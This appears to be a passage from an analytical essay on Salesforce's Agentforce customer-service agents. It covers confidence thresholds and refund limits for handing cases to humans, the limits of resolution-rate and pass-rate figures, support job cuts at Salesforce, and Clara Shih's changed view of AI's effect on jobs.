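If a company did have a reliable confidence score, it would still need to decide how low the score could fall before a person took over. Suppose the agent has probability *p* of being right, a mistake costs the company *L*, and having an employee handle the case costs *H*. If the agent acts, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *L*. If it hands over, the cost is *H*. The agent should act only when acting is cheaper:

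*p* > 1 − *H*/*L*

Suppose an employee costs $10 per case and a mistake costs $200. The agent should then act on its own only when it is more than 95% likely to be right. If a mistake costs $5,000, the threshold rises to 99.8%. A single threshold for all of an agent's work would therefore be too strict for small refunds or too loose for large ones.

The formula leaves out employees' mistakes. If employees got 2% of cases wrong, the thresholds would fall to 93% and 97.8%, because handing a case over would carry some risk too.

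It also needs calibrated scores, meaning that about 96% of the cases scored at 96% turn out right. For example, 1,000 refunds might each score 96%, which clears the 95% threshold whether or not the score is accurate. If each mistake costs $200 and the score is accurate, the agent makes 40 mistakes, costing $8,000, and the company saves $2,000 compared with paying employees to handle every case. If the agent is right only 90% of the time, it makes 100 mistakes, costing $20,000.

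A company would struggle to find out whether the agent's scores were accurate for expensive cases. To be 95% sure that the agent makes fewer than two mistakes per thousand, the company would need about 1,500 cases in a row with no mistakes, and few shops issue that many $5,000 refunds. Scores can also be wrong in ways that ordinary cases don't reveal, for instance when a customer's convincing lie makes the agent more confident.

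A fixed refund limit avoids these problems because it doesn't use the score. In the Salesforce session that featured Sophie, a presenter said a retailer wouldn't want its agent to "immediately authorize a refund, say in excess of $5,000" and would want the request to go to a human service representative first. The transcript doesn't label speakers, but the presenter appears to be Hari, the member of Salesforce's company messaging team who ran the demonstration.

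He gave the example while showing guardrails written in plain English. A money limit is safer in the code of the refund action, where the model can't misread it. The code should also add up a customer's recent refunds, or someone could get $10,000 in several smaller payments. Most retailers would want to start well below the illustrative $5,000 limit, because with the invented costs above, the agent would need to be right 99.8% of the time on refunds of that size.

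How much harm a mistake does also depends on whether the company can undo it. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility as a property of the action, which human approval doesn't change. A retailer can cancel unspent store credit, but it may never recover money sent to a fraudster. If it held agent-approved refunds for a day before paying them, it could catch some mistakes and safely let the agent handle more refunds.

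### What the handoff figures leave out

Salesforce tested Agentforce on its own support site, where the agent went live on 11 October 2024. The company reported 500,000 conversations within a few months. In early 2025, Benioff told the podcast Pioneers of AI that the agent had completed about 380,000 conversations in the previous 90 days at "an 84% accuracy and resolution rate". He said only a few customers had needed to press the button to reach a person.

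That is a lot of use, but a resolution rate doesn't measure accuracy. It typically counts conversations that ended without a person's help, which can include customers who accepted a wrong answer or gave up and left. If a hypothetical 5% of the resolved conversations contained an unnoticed mistake, that would be about 16,000 in 90 days. Benioff also didn't explain what happened in the other 16% of conversations, which is hard to reconcile with only a few customers asking for a person.

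Customers could choose between the agent and a person from the start. Those with harder problems may have gone straight to a person, which would make the agent's results look better. Most questions on a software help site also carry less risk than a refund, so a good result there is weak evidence for letting an agent pay out money.

Customer figures are even less detailed. Wiley's figure from the September 2024 launch, a rise of more than 40% in case resolution, doesn't show what share of cases the agent resolved, how many it handed over, or how often it was wrong without anyone noticing.

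Zachary Stauber, a senior director at Salesforce, describes a more careful measure of answers on the help site. His team writes realistic questions based on support data and sets criteria for a relevant, correct and complete answer to each. A language model then marks the agent's first reply as a pass or fail. The pass rate was 60% in October 2025 and 76% in a later test. Stauber says some failing answers were partly right, and that the team also tracks resolution and escalation rates, though he doesn't give them.

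The team runs this test twice a month, and an update has to match or beat the existing score before it goes live. The test is a workable answer to what Shih left open about "good results". But employees review only the answers that the model marks wrong. They have found some good answers among these, but they would not see a bad answer that the model passed. Stauber's team plans to score real conversations for qualities such as tone and empathy, and is still working out how to judge whether the answers in them are correct.

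## What Shih said agents would mean for workers, in 2024 and in 2026

When an agent handles the easy conversations and passes on the rest, employees have fewer but harder cases. Shih said in 2024 that this would make their jobs better, but by 2026 she had largely changed her mind.

In Salesforce's launch article, Shih said that many contact centres tell staff to answer quickly and move on to the next customer, which "can feel very transactional". She said that if AI agents took the basic questions, every representative would have time to "personally connect with a customer, build a relationship". That depended as much on employers as on the software, because a company whose agent saves a thousand hours of phone calls can either let its staff spend longer with customers or employ fewer of them.

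Shih gave her best example in her July interview with Fortune. A global clothing retailer couldn't hire and keep enough contact centre staff during the pandemic, and customers were waiting longer on hold. After it adopted Salesforce's Einstein AI, support issues took 15% less time to resolve, and support staff began answering sales and marketing questions as well. Shih said many of them felt they were doing the best work of their careers. She compared them to Keanu Reeves's character in *The Matrix*, who learns kung fu by download.

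The retailer was short of staff, so it had little reason to cut jobs. Einstein Service Agent was also still in pilot that July, so the results probably came from tools that helped employees answer customers, which makes them weak evidence about agents that answer customers themselves.

In a 2024 McKinsey interview, *Approaching generative AI with a beginner's mindset*, Shih said that every job would change. She named job displacement as the last of four risks, after data privacy, disinformation and discrimination, and called it "a longer-term concern". She expected AI to create new jobs that nobody could yet imagine, as the internet had.

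### What others at Salesforce said

David Schmaier, Salesforce's president and chief product officer, was blunter about the savings. In a Dreamforce interview published by Salesforce, he repeated an example from Benioff's keynote, saying that the publisher Wiley used to hire seasonal contract workers for the back-to-school rush but no longer had to with Agentforce. He also praised agents for not needing two weeks' vacation.

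In the original launch article, Mick Costigan, a vice president at Salesforce Futures, compared agents to "an infinite supply of interns". In Salesforce's later version, he compares them to "an expanded set of powerful tools". Salesforce also removed a line predicting that agents would eventually resemble full-time employees. In its editor's note, Salesforce mentioned only "new examples of how agents will impact the workplace". Shih's remarks about contact centre staff stayed the same.

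Chief operating officer Brian Millham told reporters and analysts about a "limitless digital workforce" the day before the keynote. According to *Agentforce Pushes Salesforce Forward at Dreamforce 2024*, the phrase did not appear in the keynote.

### From 9,000 support staff to 5,000

Agentforce was answering questions on Salesforce's own support site by 2025, when Benioff said on the TECHtalk podcast that he thought about half of the company's roughly 9,000 support staff could move into other roles, such as sales development. CX Today's *Salesforce Hopes to Shift Half of Its 9,000 Customer Support Agents* quotes the remark.

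Later that year Benioff told The Logan Bartlett Show that he had cut the number of customer support reps "from 9,000 heads to about 5,000, because I need less heads" (Mitchell, 2025, *Salesforce CEO Pressed on Cutting 4,000 Customer Support Reps*). He said that AI agents and employees had each handled about 1.5 million conversations over the same period, with similar customer satisfaction scores.

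Salesforce gave a gentler account, telling People Matters that Agentforce had reduced the number of support cases, so the company no longer needed to "actively backfill support engineer roles", and that it had moved hundreds of employees into professional services, sales and customer success. In February 2026, a spokesperson said that Salesforce "did not lay off 4,000 employees" and attributed the change to redeployment, unfilled vacancies and voluntary departures (Bacudo, 2026, *Salesforce disputes reports it cut 4,000 roles over AI*).

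Most of this is consistent. If "hundreds" means fewer than a thousand, redeployment explains less than a quarter of a 4,000-person reduction, and most of the rest would be jobs that people left and Salesforce didn't fill. The same spokesperson's claim that the company "did not replace 4,000 roles with AI" is harder to accept, because Salesforce had said it stopped filling vacancies because of Agentforce.

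Some employees did get the kind of work Shih had promised. A Salesforce article describes Kristen Chuck, who spent more than eight years in technical support and now relays customers' problems to the people who develop the product. Ankita Piludaria moved to contract renewals, where her technical knowledge helps when customers cite faults as a reason to leave. Salesforce picked these examples of new work, and both women had to leave support to get it.

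Other companies made different choices. CX Today reports that Gucci retrained its service staff to sell and that its contact centre revenue rose by 30%, which is close to Shih's retailer example. Critics of Benioff pointed to ServiceNow, a competitor that kept its support headcount steady even though, by Mitchell's account, AI was handling 75% of queries. Employers can cut jobs when an agent handles most of the questions, but they don't have to.

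### Call centre jobs elsewhere

Global call centre employment has fallen 5.3% from its December 2023 peak, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*. The latest eight quarterly readings were each lower than a year earlier, the only such declines among 70 readings since 2009. The peak came ten months before Agentforce went on general sale, so agents of this kind can't explain the start of the decline.

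The Philippines is an exception. Its contact centres and related outsourcing firms employ 1.68 million people, according to the industry's association, cited in *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (Ayeng, 2026). They added about 60,000 workers in 2025. J.C. Punongbayan, an economist at the University of the Philippines, warns in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) that AI could have displaced workers even as the industry grew. Firms may have cut some jobs while adding others, and they might have hired more people without AI.

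AI may even be helping the Philippines gain work. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that companies can trade labour across borders more easily when language is less of an obstacle. If that partly explains the growth, some of the new Philippine jobs have moved from other countries, which would be consistent with a falling world total.

These figures count jobs, so they can't show whether the remaining staff spend more time on difficult problems and relationships.

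### What changed Shih's mind

At Meta, Shih ran a group that built agents to answer customers' messages to businesses on WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram. In autumn 2025 she saw the company's internal agents match and sometimes beat some of her top employees. "You feel radicalized in that moment when you see it working," she told Angelo (2026) in *‘You feel radicalized’*.

Shih described how she had seen agents change product development in an interview with Casey Newton in late August 2026, Platformer's *How AI agents "radicalized" a top Meta exec into quitting her job*. A new product used to start with an idea, then go through user interviews, mock-ups and a requirements document, which went to three kinds of engineer. With agents, one or two people could come up with an idea, generate a prototype and test it on real and simulated users. A smaller team than before then built the finished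 product. She said her group applied the same approach to marketing, distribution and privacy, with experts reviewing the final output.

Shih began taking down advertisements for entry-level jobs because, she said, she could use AI and was "under so much pressure to deliver fast". A manager under that pressure may stop hiring beginners even if they would be worth training over several years.

Newton asked whether the people building Agentforce and Meta's business agents had discussed whether customers would hire fewer staff. Shih said it was "in the backs of our minds", but that they were excited about what they were building. She had believed support staff would automate their rote tasks and move on to complex problems and relationships. She said of this, "I think that has been a little true, but primarily not been true."

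This is a notable admission from someone who led the Agentforce launch, but Shih gave no figures to support it. Her observations from Meta were mostly about product development, not customer support, and she now runs a nonprofit whose work matters more if the problem is serious. Salesforce's headcount is better evidence for her conclusion about support jobs.

Her doubts may also predate autumn 2025. Rumage (2026), in *As AI Changes Hiring, This New Nonprofit Wants to Help Gen Z*, gives February 2025 as the date of an essay in which Shih compared AI's possible effect on jobs to the loss of American manufacturing work to China.

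Shih left her post at Meta in spring 2026 and started the New Work Foundation, though she still advises Meta. Under the name Dear CC, the foundation offers young people free help finding work. One tool, Field Report, shows pay, openings and exposure to AI for the occupations linked to a college major. JobClaw, an AI agent, searches for jobs, and an app called Game Plan puts rejected applicants in touch with each other and with a mentor. Shih said the mentors are human because young jobseekers didn't want an AI mentor.

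Entry-level openings have fallen 17% since 2019, according to the foundation's data. AI cannot account for all of that fall, because 2019 was well before ChatGPT. Shih accepted that interest rates and the wider economy had contributed, but she said enough studies had isolated AI as the direct cause of "a lot of this job loss".

The research is less settled than that. The Straits Times cites a Stanford study from August 2026 that found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations lagged behind that of their peers, largely because of weaker hiring. The study presents these results as descriptive rather than causal. In June, Yale's Budget Lab found no clear relationship between AI use and changes in US employment.

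### Autor's three cases

Shih now uses three cases from the MIT economist David Autor to explain the effect on jobs. In her summary of his work, the outcome depends on how many of a job's tasks AI automates and which ones.

In the first case, AI automates so many tasks that it directly replaces some workers. Shih's examples are translation and customer service. Some jobs survive, but the occupation is no longer a good one to enter or stay in.

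The second is what she calls "the happy case". AI takes the routine tasks, and people spend more time on the ones that need expertise. The work also becomes cheaper, so customers may buy enough more of it to keep employment growing, an effect known as the Jevons paradox. She expects this for software engineers and radiologists.

In the third, AI automates the expert tasks, and many more people can do the job. Shih's example is taxi driving. Satellite navigation replaced drivers' knowledge of the streets, and apps such as Uber brought in many new drivers. Passengers took more rides, but demand eventually levelled off while drivers kept joining. The number of jobs rose, but their quality fell.

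In 2024 Shih described customer support as the happy case. She now puts it in the first case. Her retailer story also partly fits the third, although she doesn't say so. If software can give any representative the knowledge to answer sales questions, the retailer can hire people who lack that knowledge and perhaps pay them less. A 2025 study cited by The Straits Times found that AI assistance raised the number of customer issues resolved per hour by 15%, with the largest gains among less experienced workers. Those larger gains for beginners reduce the advantage of long experience.

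Shih also predicted that one in five corporate roles would be "especially" challenged. These jobs consist of preparing something for a colleague, such as a slide deck for a salesperson. The salesperson may find it quicker to ask an AI for one than to coordinate with several colleagues.

### Meta's agents fell short

In the week of the Platformer interview, Reuters reported that agents had disappointed Meta. According to *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), executives working on Project OT had explored cutting many teams by as much as 60%. AI would do much of the daily work, and smaller groups of employees would oversee it. Meta laid off 10% of its staff in May but called off planning for a second round in November.

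Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI* summarises Meta's internal data. Code changes to the company's internal platforms rose 220% in a year, but changes that reached users rose only 36%. Major technical and security incidents rose 40%, and the time staff spent resolving them rose 70%. In June, hackers used a new AI customer support tool to get into prominent Instagram accounts. Mark Zuckerberg told employees in July that agents had not advanced as fast as he expected, though he predicted improvement within three to six months.

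Meta confirmed the project but said it had never intended to cut 60% of its whole workforce, and that its scenarios had always included moving people to other jobs. Reuters couldn't establish why Zuckerberg changed course. Staff were in open revolt and some investors were unhappy about AI spending, so the agents' performance may not have been decisive.

Shih's account can still be accurate. Two people may build a prototype in a day, but the company then has to check it, connect it to other systems and keep it running for billions of users. The Reuters figures suggest that Meta sped up prototyping much more than this later work. They also show that workers are at risk even if agents fail, because managers can cancel entry-level jobs when they expect the software to do the work.

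### Who will take the hard cases?

Shih told Platformer that people need enough experience in a field to give an AI the right context and then "review and critique and refine" its output. She didn't want very junior employees passing on AI answers they couldn't judge.

Shih's safeguards for agents also need experienced people. When an agent escalates a case, someone has to judge whether the refund is justified or the customer is lying. Many people learn to do this by answering easier questions first. If agents answer those questions and companies hire fewer beginners, there may eventually be too few people able to handle the escalated cases. This is an inference from Shih's remarks, which did not apply the point to escalation.

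The shortage could take years to appear. Suppose a contact centre has 100 representatives, loses a fifth of them each year and stops hiring. After two years it has 64, all with at least two years' experience, and may handle difficult cases better than before. But to stay at that size, it must then hire about 13 people a year, who will have few easy cases to learn from.

Salesforce already draws on this kind of experience. When Stauber needed to double his evaluation team, he recruited from the support department, according to Salesforce (2026). A department that doesn't replace people who leave will have fewer such recruits to offer. A shortage can also mean that other staff have to fill in. Klarna, the Swedish payments company, reportedly had marketing, engineering and legal staff answering the phones after relying too heavily on AI for customer service, as Mitchell notes.

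At Dreamforce in September 2024, reporters raised the loss of entry-level jobs. Ben Kus, the technology chief of Box, replied that higher productivity would create new work, and Salesforce's chief people officer, Nathalie Scardino, pointed to education and internships. According to *Agentforce Pushes Salesforce Forward at Dreamforce 2024*, neither fully explained how beginners would get practical experience.

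Better agents could reduce the need for reviewers, and AI could help beginners learn faster. However, someone who resolves more cases with an AI's help hasn't necessarily learned to notice when the AI is wrong. Punongbayan recommends paid apprenticeships and supervised progression into harder work. A contact centre could do this by reserving some easy cases for trainees and having experienced staff review their answers. The centre would then be paying people for work an agent could do more cheaply, which is hard to defend when managers are under the kind of pressure Shih described at Meta.
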